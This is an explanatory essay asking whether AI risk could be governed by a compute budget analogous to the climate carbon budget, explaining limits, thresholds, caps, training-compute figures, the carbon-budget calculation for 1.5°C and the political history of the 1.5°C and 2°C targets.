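# Could AI have a carbon budget? Compute limits, capability red lines and risk budgets

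## What a limit, a threshold and a budget are

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. Because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, climate scientists can convert a temperature limit into a remaining carbon budget. For 1.5°C, this is the number of tonnes humanity can still emit with a stated chance of staying within the limit. A government can divide the budget by this year's emissions to work out how many years it would last at the current rate.

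AI risk has no such number. Interest in one has grown as the companies that build the most powerful AI systems have begun to talk openly about slowing down. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposes that the company publish three measures: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. By early December 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was releasing figures too. The two companies agree on measuring but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they want different units and would slow down at different levels.

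Whether AI could have a countable allowance depends on what sort of number people have in mind, and several sorts go by similar names.

### Speed limits, tax thresholds, fishing quotas and radiation doses

A *limit* is a level of something that nobody should exceed. A speed limit, for example, applies at every moment and isn't used up, so a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour all morning may do the same all afternoon. It also applies to each driver separately, so one car's speed doesn't affect how fast another may go.

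A *trigger threshold* is a level at which duties begin. Someone whose income passes the tax-free allowance has to pay tax on the rest, but may go on earning. Because crossing the line is legal, a government can put it in slightly the wrong place and move it later, and the mistake will only result in some unnecessary or missing paperwork. Setting a trigger threshold therefore requires less evidence than setting a level that people may not cross.

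A *cap* is a binding maximum on a quantity, either for one project or for everyone together. It differs from a limit mostly in enforcement. No court can fine anyone because warming has passed the 1.5°C limit, whereas a cap applies to something that an identifiable party controls, such as a power station's emissions or a trawler's catch.

A *budget* is a finite total that people can divide among themselves and use up over time. With fishing quotas, for example, an authority sets the tonnage of cod that the whole fleet may land in a season, and every tonne one boat lands leaves less for the others. This cap on the fleet is also a budget because the boats use it up. The authority sets a new one each season because the fish reproduce.

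Some radiation-protection rules give a worker a maximum dose for a whole lifetime, a budget that never refills. A technician who has used three quarters of it by forty has one quarter left for the rest of a career, and can't buy more from a colleague. Everyone shares the carbon budget, as the fleet shares the cod, but like the lifetime dose it does not, for practical purposes, refill.

The fifth term, *red line*, refers to a capability or use of AI that people want to forbid outright, or that should halt development when it appears. A typical candidate is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A red line is defined by the kind of capability or use, not by an amount, so nobody can use up half of it. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular model has the capability, which takes a test and a pass mark.

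Nearly all of these numbers rest on a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for something hard to measure. Speed is a proxy for the danger to pedestrians, and a radiation badge reading is a proxy for the chance of cancer. Proxies fail in unusual cases. For example, a drunk driver going 25 miles an hour is within the limit but still dangerous.

### What there is to count in AI

The usual candidate for AI's proxy is *compute*, the computing power used to build or run an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs, alongside data and algorithms (the methods by which a system learns). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to withhold, but compute needs physical chips. Large projects need thousands of them in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, so outsiders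 can detect the activity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and a small number of companies dominate the key steps in making them. The amount of calculation can also be measured.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. AI totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. These figures count total operations rather than operations per second, much as a car's odometer shows miles driven rather than speed.

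Developers use compute in two ways. The first is *training*, in which a program builds the model by processing enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at its task. The compute needed depends mainly on the number of weights and the amount of data processed. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

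*Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but many copies of a model can run at once, and inference continues to use compute for as long as people use the model. Newer "reasoning" models also use extra compute on each answer, which improves their results but isn't included in a count of training compute.

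*Frontier model* usually means one of the most capable models of its day. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,500 AI models, defines it more strictly as a model that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. The compute needed to qualify rises every year. Epoch also has a "large-scale" category, with a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A rule with a rising threshold like the first always covers about the same number of developers, while a rule with a fixed threshold covers more of them as computing gets cheaper.

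A *capability test* measures what a model can do, rather than the compute that goes into it. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or breaking into a computer network, and score the results. Epoch AI combines many such tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Scores like these can be used to set a limit or a red line, but not a budget, which needs quantities that can be added together. FLOP can be added, at least arithmetically, but test scores can't, because two models that each score 80 are not equivalent to one that scores 160.

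### The largest training runs

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Dividing the FLOP by the chip time gives an average of roughly 560 trillion operations a second per chip.

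Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays newer figures from the *New York Times*. By those figures, OpenAI's GPT models went from 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly an octillion, or 10^27, for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which is about fifty million times as many.

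Epoch finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, Grok 4's figure would have grown to roughly 4 × 10^27 by December 2026, about four times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The data are too uncertain to show whether growth has slowed. Epoch grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and the figures for the newest models tend to be the least accurate or missing altogether. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) points out that most of the known values are outsiders' estimates and that companies have reported few of them directly. The companies have the numbers but do not publish them, and *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) adds that almost all the leading models of the past year lack even a crude public estimate.

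Sastry and colleagues' claim that compute is easy to measure, report and verify therefore holds for whoever runs the chips, or for an inspector with access to the records, but not yet for the public. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its test scores. Checked against models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable. But these estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are derived from capability scores.

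### One figure, three jobs

The figure 10^26 FLOP could be a trigger threshold, meaning that anyone who trains a model with more compute than that must tell the government and test the model for dangers. Most compute figures in existing law are trigger thresholds. Developers may exceed the threshold by any amount, provided they carry out the duties it triggers.

The same figure could instead be a cap on each training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing "compute caps" by physically limiting how chips connect to one another, so that nobody could join enough of them for a giant run. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have made Grok 4's training run illegal.

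Such a cap would restrain the total much less than it seems to. The largest data centre that Epoch knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it worked as efficiently as the chips that trained Grok 4, it could repeat that model's training run in about a week. At that efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 33 hours, so the data centre could complete more than 260 in a year, all within the cap.

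The figure's third role is as a unit of account. Suppose governments agreed to limit training worldwide to a total of 10^28 FLOP, or one hundred units of 10^26. Training another Grok 4 would use five units and leave ninety-five for everybody else. Colossus 2 alone could use all one hundred in four and a half months. Governments would have to decide who gets the units, whether holders can sell them, whether inference counts, and whether the budget renews every January, like a cod quota, or never, like a lifetime dose limit.

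Only this third arrangement is a budget, because one developer's training run reduces what is left for the others. Unlike the other arrangements, it assumes that the danger depends on total compute. The equivalent assumption holds for carbon dioxide, since a tonne warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it. A shared total makes sense for AI if ten runs of 10^26 FLOP are about as dangerous as one run of 10^27. If nearly all the danger lies in the single most powerful model, a cap on each run fits better, and a shared total would mostly restrict harmless work.

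### How much danger, and how much compute

Setting any limit, threshold or budget requires a value judgement about how much danger is acceptable and a scientific estimate of how much of some measurable quantity produces that much danger.

Setting a speed limit takes both evidence and a value judgment. A town council can use crash data to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to die when hit by a car at 20 miles an hour, and how much likelier at 30, but it has to decide for itself how many deaths a quicker journey is worth. Similarly, governments chose the 1.5°C limit in climate policy, and they also have to choose the odds they want of staying below it. Scientists can then use physics to calculate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide can still be emitted.

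How much AI risk to accept and how much risk a given amount of compute creates are separate questions. If a parliament decided tomorrow to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, nobody could tell it how many FLOP that allows. Even with a perfect formula for converting FLOP into danger, the parliament would still have to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic involves both kinds of question. Which unit to measure in is largely a scientific matter, since some units track danger better than others. When to slow down also depends on how much risk a company, or the public, is willing to take.

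The two questions are harder to keep apart when the science is uncertain. Suppose researchers found that serious danger begins at 10^28 FLOP in a single run, give or take a factor of 30. A regulator who goes by the central estimate would cap runs at 10^28, well above any run in the public record. A regulator who wants to be safe even if the estimate is thirty times too high would cap them at about 3 × 10^26, which Grok 4 had passed by 2025. The two regulators would differ only in how much caution they thought the same finding called for.

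## How scientists calculate the carbon budget

Scientists can convert a temperature limit into a number of tonnes of carbon dioxide because when people emit it hardly affects how much warming it causes. A tonne emitted in 1960 and a tonne emitted in 2010 will have about the same effect on the temperature in 2050. A chart of the warming caused by carbon dioxide against the total ever emitted is close to a straight line, whose slope is the warming per tonne.

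### Why the line is nearly straight

Carbon dioxide traps heat by absorbing infrared radiation in certain bands of wavelengths, and the gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the centre of those bands. Each extra tonne therefore traps less heat than the one before. The heat trapped grows roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so every doubling adds about the same amount. If nothing else changed, a graph of warming against total emissions would therefore curve.

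The air held about 278 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1750 and will average 427.7 in 2026, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest yearly accounts from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group. Adding 100 parts per million would have multiplied the 1750 concentration by 1.36, but it multiplies the 2026 concentration by only 1.23 and traps about a third less extra heat. If nothing else changed, the line would flatten as total emissions grew.

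The oceans and the land absorb around half of the carbon dioxide people emit, but seawater that has already taken up a lot of it absorbs a smaller share of the next tonne, and warming weakens forests and soils as stores of carbon. According to the Global Carbon Project's *The Global Carbon Budget* (2025), the land absorbed 25% less over 2015–2024, and the ocean 7% less, than they would have without climate change and variability. As emissions accumulate, more of each tonne therefore stays in the air, but each tonne in the air causes less warming than the one before. These two effects roughly cancel over the range of emissions that matters for policy, so warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions.

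The timing of emissions makes little difference to the eventual warming because another two effects roughly cancel. The deep ocean warms very slowly, drawing heat away from the surface. As it warms, it draws away less, which would let the surface go on warming for centuries after emissions stopped. But the ocean also keeps removing carbon dioxide from the air over those centuries, which reduces the heat trapped, so the surface temperature stays roughly level.

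The effects match partly because the same slow mixing carries both heat and carbon into the deep ocean. But no law of physics guarantees the match, so scientists had to establish it by running climate models and checking them against observations.

### The papers of 2009

Before 2009, climate researchers mostly framed targets as yearly emissions or as the concentration at which carbon dioxide should level off. Three papers published that year gave them a reason to count total emissions over time instead.

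*The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (Matthews et al., 2009) starts from three results of modelling experiments. The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide did not depend on how much was already in the air. The total that people could emit for a given final temperature did not depend on when they emitted it. The warming from a single burst of emissions stayed about constant for decades to centuries. Together, these results mean that the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions is fixed.

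Myles Allen's group at Oxford used a different method, running simple climate models through a wide range of emission pathways, some peaking early and others late. Peak warming depended on total emissions and very little on the pathway. A trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of which people had already emitted, led to a most likely peak of 2°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. Scientists often count only the carbon in carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a trillion tonnes is equivalent to 3,670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

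The third paper added probabilities to the totals and accounted for other greenhouse gases. In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, Meinshausen and colleagues (2009) used a simplified model that was fast enough to run many thousands of times. They varied 82 of its settings and favoured combinations that reproduced measurements, including surface temperatures since 1850 and the heat absorbed by the oceans. They then drew 600 of these combinations, paired each with one of ten versions of the carbon cycle, and ran nearly a thousand emission pathways through them. They estimated each pathway's probability of passing 2°C as the share of its runs that did so.

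Emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2049 would give a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and emitting 1,440 billion would give a 50% chance. Limiting the chance to 20% would mean emitting no more than about 890 billion tonnes. Burning all the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release about 2,800 billion. Total emissions over the period predict the eventual warming much better than emissions in a single early year, such as 2020.

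The 25% probability was itself uncertain. It ranged from 10% to 42% when Meinshausen and colleagues used other published estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. That range is wide, but it applies to a definite number of tonnes, which a government can use.

### The slope of the line

The slope is now called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that it was "likely" 1.0 to 2.3°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, meaning a chance of at least two in three. Per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the range is 0.27 to 0.63°C, with a best estimate of 0.45°C.

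At the best estimate, each hundredth of a degree of warming corresponds to about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly half a year of the world's emissions. The quantities used to calculate the budget have errors of several hundredths of a degree, which matter because the amount left for 1.5°C is now small.

### The five terms

The crudest possible budget would take the limit, subtract the warming so far and divide by the TCRE. The IPCC's method does this with some corrections. Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*, sets out five terms, which fit together like this:

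remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − warming still to come − warming from other gases and aerosols) ÷ TCRE − extra feedbacks − emissions since the baseline

The last item is an accounting adjustment, needed because the figure for warming so far is an average over a past decade. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update by a large international team, gives current values for the other items.

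In the carbon budget calculation, warming so far means only the warming that people have caused. Measured temperatures also include natural swings such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which can push a single year well above the trend. For 2016–2025, observed warming averaged 1.26°C above 1850–1900, and Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24°C of it to people. They put human-induced warming between 1.0 and 1.5°C, so the likely error is large compared with the warming left before 1.5°C.

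The TCRE, which converts degrees into tonnes, is the second term. Forster and colleagues use the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C.

Scientists then subtract the warming that past carbon dioxide emissions would still cause after emissions stopped, called the zero emissions commitment. If it were 0.2°C, new emissions could cause 0.2°C less warming before reaching the limit. The IPCC's central estimate is zero, because the effects of the ocean's heat and carbon uptake cancel out, so the term usually drops out of the calculation. The true value could be somewhat above or below zero.

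The fourth term, the most awkward, covers other gases and aerosols. Methane and nitrous oxide also warm the planet. Aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from sulphur in coal and oil, reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. When countries stop burning coal to limit climate change, they also emit fewer aerosols, so less of the warming is offset. Forster and colleagues allow 0.10°C for these effects combined.

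That 0.10°C relies on a forecast of emissions other than carbon dioxide, including those from rice paddies and cattle. It assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%, in line with a general shift to net zero carbon dioxide emissions. The carbon budget could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how well the cuts go.

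The fifth term covers feedbacks that the others leave out, such as carbon released by thawing permafrost. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C handled these with what Rogelj calls a crude blanket deduction of 100 billion tonnes, kept separate from the main figures. By 2021, IPCC scientists had estimated these feedbacks at 26 billion tonnes for each further degree of warming, give or take 97 billion. For the 0.26°C between 1.24 and 1.5°C, this comes to about 7 billion tonnes, give or take 25 billion.

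### The calculation for 2026

For a limit of 1.5°C, with the zero emissions commitment at zero, the first step is to find how much warming is left for new carbon dioxide:

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C

Dividing by the TCRE turns this into tonnes:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

This allowance starts from the middle of 2016–2025, around the beginning of 2021, because 1.24°C is the average over that decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Adding the 7 billion for feedbacks gives 220 billion to subtract:

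360 − 220 = 140 billion tonnes

The published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. The gap between this and the figure calculated above is due to rounding. Ten billion tonnes corresponds to less than 0.005°C of warming, and the inputs above have only two decimal places.

At 2025's rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little over three years. Forster and colleagues also use the temperature trend to estimate when warming will reach 1.5°C. Human-induced warming had reached 1.37°C by 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade, which takes it to that level around 2030. The two estimates are reassuringly close, though they needn't match exactly because other gases and aerosols also affect the date.

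If the other gases and aerosols turn out to contribute 0.15°C instead of 0.10°C, the warming left for carbon dioxide falls to 0.11°C, which allows about 244 billion tonnes. Subtracting 220 billion leaves 24 billion, or seven months of emissions, and another 0.01°C from the other gases and aerosols would eliminate nearly all of that.

A change of 0.05°C in this term is quite possible. Better models of aerosols alone have cut the budget by about 100 billion tonnes since 2021, equivalent to 0.045°C. The same error matters much less for a higher limit. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts the budget for 2°C at 1,055 billion tonnes, so a 0.05°C change, equivalent to 111 billion tonnes, would remove about a tenth of it.

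### What a 50% chance covers

A 50% budget means that if the world emits exactly 130 billion more tonnes, and everything else goes as assumed, there is an even chance that warming will end up above 1.5°C. Rogelj interprets it more practically, as an even chance that governments will have to tighten their policies along the way.

Better odds of staying within the temperature limit require a smaller budget. The odds come from uncertainty in the TCRE, which has about a five in six chance of being below 0.63°C, the top of its likely range. Using 0.63 in place of 0.45 gives 0.16 ÷ 0.63 × 1,000, or 254 billion tonnes, and subtracting 220 leaves 34 billion. Climate Change Tracker, a site that presents the same team's data, gives a similar figure of 30 billion for an 83% chance in *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026). At 2026's rate of emissions, the world used up those 30 billion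 tonnes by about September.

These percentages reflect only uncertainty in the TCRE. Forster and colleagues' main probabilities exclude the possibility that past emissions will cause more warming, as well as uncertainty about other gases and feedbacks. When these are included, some budgets for a high likelihood of staying within low temperature limits are negative.

A negative budget means that warming would pass the limit even if emissions stopped today. To get back below it, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. For small amounts, removing a tonne should undo roughly the warming caused by emitting one. Some model studies find that the two effects match less closely when the excess is large, so a tonne removed later may not fully make up for a tonne emitted now.

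Uncertainty about warming so far has an even bigger effect. With the other terms unchanged, the budget would grow by more than 500 billion tonnes if warming so far were actually 1.0°C instead of 1.24°C, and nothing would remain if it were 1.5°C. A regulator who wants a cautious figure therefore has to check which uncertainties the odds include before choosing a percentage.

### How scientists count the emissions

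The budget is of little use unless people know how fast they are using it up. Researchers at the Global Carbon Project calculate fossil emissions from records of energy use and cement production. For deforestation and other changes in land use, they use models that track the carbon lost when people clear land and gained when they let it regrow. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* estimates total emissions in 2025 at 42.8 billion tonnes, plus or minus 3.2 billion. Changes in land use account for about a tenth of the total but contribute more of the uncertainty than fossil fuels do.

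Researchers can also check emissions estimates by separately estimating how much carbon accumulates in the air, the ocean and the land, because the totals should match. People emitted 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025. The air gained 4.4 billion tonnes, the ocean 3.2 billion and the land 3.6 billion, which leaves 0.5 billion, or about 4%, unexplained.

Scientists also revise their estimates of past emissions as methods improve. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the new edition raises estimates of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide over time than scientists had thought. The correction is small for any one year but adds up to about 3 billion tonnes over a decade.

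### What people emitted and what scientists re-estimated

The published carbon budget changes for two reasons. People use it up by emitting carbon dioxide, and scientists revise their estimate of how large it was to begin with.

The largest upward revision came early. The IPCC first published carbon budgets in 2013, and its 2021 budget for 1.5°C was about 300 billion tonnes larger than the 2013 one, after allowing for emissions in between. Climate models had reproduced past warming imperfectly, and the early method carried their errors into projections of future warming. Newer methods correct these errors before projecting ahead.

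Rogelj finds that the carbon budget in the 2021 assessment is virtually the same as in the 2018 special report, after adjusting for emissions in between. The 2021 figure was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, with a central range of 300 to 900 billion. Adding two years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year gives a 2018 figure of roughly 580 billion from the start of 2018.

Many of the underlying estimates changed. IPCC scientists lowered their estimate of warming up to 2006–2015 from 0.97 to 0.94°C, which added about 65 billion tonnes to the central budget. They also moved feedbacks into the main estimate. Dozens of changes to the figures for other gases cancelled out, which Rogelj puts down to "pure luck".

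By the start of 2026, the budget had fallen from 500 billion tonnes to 130 billion. People had emitted about 250 billion of the 370 billion difference. Most of the other 120 billion or so came off because updated models gave aerosols a stronger cooling effect, which means more hidden warming will emerge as the air gets cleaner. A newer set of emission scenarios took off about 10 billion, and a slightly higher estimate of warming so far took off a few tens of billions. These parts are rounded and add up to a little over 120 billion.

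Forster's team had also estimated the budget at 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, counting from the start of 2025, as Phys.org reported in *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years*. The estimate stayed the same even though people then emitted about 42 billion tonnes. According to Climate Change Tracker, the team's estimate of human-induced warming rose less than expected, which offset the year's emissions. A difference of 0.02°C is enough to offset that amount.

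| Estimate for a 50% chance of 1.5°C | Counted from the start of | Budget (billion tonnes) | Emitted since the row above | Change from re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC special report, 2018 | 2018 | about 580 | – | – |
| IPCC assessment, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | about 80 | about 0 |
| Forster's team, June 2025 | 2025 | 130 | about 210 | about −160 |
| Forster and colleagues, June 2026 | 2026 | 130 | about 42 | about +42 |

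Estimates of the remaining budget can rise when scientists correct earlier figures, but past emissions still count against it, including the 42 billion tonnes emitted in 2025. Similarly, if a worker's badge overstated their lifetime radiation dose, correcting the reading shows that more of their allowance is left, but it doesn't undo any of the exposure.

The newest estimate of the remaining budget, from the Global Carbon Project's announcement *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (10 November 2026), is 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion. The group's previous edition gave 170 billion, so its estimate fell by less than half of a year's emissions, presumably because re-estimation offset the rest.

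The 150 billion tonnes is harder to compare with Forster and colleagues' 130 billion, because the announcement doesn't give a starting date. If both budgets run from the start of 2026, the gap is 20 billion tonnes, or less than a hundredth of a degree of warming. If the larger one runs from the start of 2027, the gap is about 63 billion tonnes, or nearly three hundredths of a degree. Either gap is too little warming for anyone to notice, but it equals months or more of the world's emissions.

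### Conditions for a budget

Carbon dioxide can have a budget because five conditions hold, at least approximately. A budget for compute, or for anything else about AI, would need a counterpart to each.

1. The harm depends on a running total. Carbon dioxide meets this condition because the warming it causes persists for centuries. Methane doesn't, because most of it breaks down within a couple of decades. A steady flow of methane leads to a roughly steady amount in the air, so the rate of emission matters more than the sum. This is why methane enters the carbon budget as a correction and has no comparable budget of its own.

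2. The link between the total and the harm is stable and close to proportional. The central estimate of the TCRE was the same in 2021 as in 2018, and past emissions are a fair guide to what the next tonne will do. If warming had stayed near zero up to some unknown total and then jumped, a century of measurements would have given no warning of where to stop.

3. A tonne counts the same wherever and whenever someone emits it. Carbon dioxide from Texas and from Shanghai mixes through the whole atmosphere, so governments can divide one total among countries and years without changing the warming. Soot fails this test, since the damage to people's lungs depends on who lives downwind.

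4. People can measure the total. The uncertainty in yearly emissions of carbon dioxide is about 7%, and researchers can check the accounts against the air itself. They don't need every emitter to be honest to know roughly how much of the budget has gone.

5. Scientists can state the uncertainty. They can turn the uncertainty in the TCRE into odds, and show how far the answer moves when another term is wrong. The 1.5°C budget is now smaller than some of its own error bars, but governments can see that, and can choose a lower figure if they want better odds.

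## How the 1.5°C limit was chosen, and the case against climate targets

A carbon budget is calculated from a temperature limit that people have to choose. Through decades of reports, summits and lobbying, governments settled on 2°C and then on 1.5°C. They agreed on 1.5°C before they asked scientists about it. Critics have since objected to climate targets on many grounds, including that they are too strict and that they are too lax. Most of these objections would apply to a limit on anything.

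### From 2°C to 1.5°C

The economist William Nordhaus of Yale University was probably the first person to suggest 2°C. In the 1970s he remarked in passing that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014). In 1990 a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute considered several ways to limit climate change, including caps on sea-level rise and on carbon dioxide in the air. They suggested a temperature limit of 2°C but didn't think it was safe, and wrote that ecosystems might suffer rapid and unpredictable damage beyond 1°C.

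When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, they promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the term. The German government's advisers on global change proposed 2°C as the upper limit of a tolerable range in 1995, as the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) recounts in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*. The European Union's environment ministers, including Angela Merkel, backed it a year later. American diplomats resisted it for longer and reportedly removed it from a draft statement at the 2008 G8 summit. The 2°C limit entered UN agreements at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010.

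People who took part in choosing the target disagree about how much science shaped the choice. Rahmstorf describes almost twenty years of intense discussion among scientists and officials. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the physicist often called the father of the 2°C target, said in 2010 that it was "clearly a political goal" (reprinted in The New York Times, *Getting Over the 2 Degree Limit on Global Warming*, 2014). *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) agrees with Schellnhuber, pointing out that no scientific assessment ever recommended a particular target and that governments chose 2°C as a compromise between what seemed achievable and what seemed tolerable.

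Small island states wanted a lower limit because rising seas threaten them first. *Dreaming the impossible dream* (Hood, 2023) reports that in the late 2000s most scientists dismissed 1.5°C as unrealistic and most countries saw no need for it. At Copenhagen the islands won only a promise that governments would consider 1.5°C by 2015, according to AirClim's *Global climate targets*. A UN expert review then helped their case by advising governments to push the limit as low as they could, though it found the science on 1.5°C "less robust". More than a hundred countries came to support 1.5°C, eventually joined by the EU and the United States. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it, the Saudis to the end, according to Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi climate expert whom Hood interviewed. The Paris wording, "well below 2°C" with "efforts" towards 1.5°C, was a compromise between the two sides.

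Huq called the 1.5°C limit "a moral target" and compared it to a whip for making everybody go faster. He cared more about whether it raised ambition than whether the world achieved it.

### A report to order

According to *Why 1.5° C Matters* (Allen, 2023), the inclusion of 1.5°C took researchers "almost completely by surprise". Myles Allen, whose group had helped to establish the carbon budget in 2009, became one of the scientists in charge of the opening chapter of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C. Some of the more sceptical governments had made that report a condition of accepting the number. IPCC authors may rely only on published research, and at the start of 2016 most of the research they needed did not exist. They had a little over two years to write the report, whereas a normal assessment takes six or seven.

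They also had to decide what the governments had agreed to. Negotiators in Paris believed that the world had already warmed by 0.85°C. Climate researchers have since found more old temperature records and concluded that the late nineteenth century was about 0.1°C cooler than they had thought. On the revised figures, warming in the decade before Paris was around 1°C. The negotiators thought they were leaving room for another 0.65°C, but they were leaving about 0.5°C. Allen says we'll never find out whether they would have chosen the same limit had they known.

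The report came out in October 2018 and compared a world at 1.5°C of warming with one at 2°C. It estimated that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would lose all its summer ice about once a century at 1.5°C, but at least once a decade at 2°C. By 2100, seas would rise about 10 centimetres less at 1.5°C than at 2°C, which would spare up to 10 million people from the risks of sea-level rise.

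These figures gave 1.5°C much of the scientific support it had lacked in Paris. Both climate targets "originated more in opinion than in evidence", as McGushin, Tcholakov and Hajat (2018) put it in *Climate Change and Human Health*, but evidence for them has since emerged. Comparing 1.5°C with 2°C can show that the lower temperature is better, but not that 1.5°C is the right place to stop, since a comparison of 1°C with 1.5°C would presumably favour 1°C. Governments had asked what the benefits of 1.5°C would be and whether it was feasible, but not which temperature to choose.

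In *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023), the sociologist Béatrice Cointe and the historian of science Hélène Guillemot examine how a target that almost nobody thought reachable became the reference point for climate action. They call the process "political calibration". Diplomats considered what scientists could support when they chose the number, and scientists then organised their research around it, so each group came to depend on the other. They see 1.5°C as a continuation of the history of 2°C, but argue that because it is much more demanding, it exposed tensions that the older target had hidden.

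This history doesn't invalidate the 1.5°C limit, because how much danger to accept was always a value judgement, and elected governments have a better claim to make it than the IPCC does. But the order of events undercuts the common belief that scientists discovered a dangerous threshold at 1.5°C and politicians then adopted it.

### No cliff edge at 1.5°C

Knutti and colleagues looked for such a line and didn't find one. Average rainfall, the temperature of the hottest days and many other physical quantities change roughly in step with global temperature, at least up to about 4°C of warming. Harm to people grows faster than temperature. The number of very hot days, for example, increases about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. But the harm doesn't jump at any single temperature. Some local systems have thresholds, such as an ice sheet that can't regrow once it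 has melted. The researchers saw little evidence of a threshold for the planet as a whole, and wrote that if one exists, nobody yet knows where it is.

In a 2025 interview with Grist, Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, called 1.5°C and 2°C "arbitrary numbers", picked because they are whole numbers or halves.

Defenders of the targets mostly concede this and say it doesn't matter. Richard Betts of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, compares 2°C to a speed limit. The danger of driving at a given speed varies with the road, the weather and the car, but setting a separate limit for every combination would be unworkable, so the authorities use judgement to pick one that works reasonably well overall. Knutti and colleagues use the same comparison, and in Carbon Brief's *Scientists weigh in on two degrees target for curbing global warming*, Reto Knutti describes 2°C as an easily understood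 anchor. Joeri Rogelj, who helped to write both the Knutti critique and the special report, says in a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate that 1.5°C is a political target but "was not pulled out of thin air".

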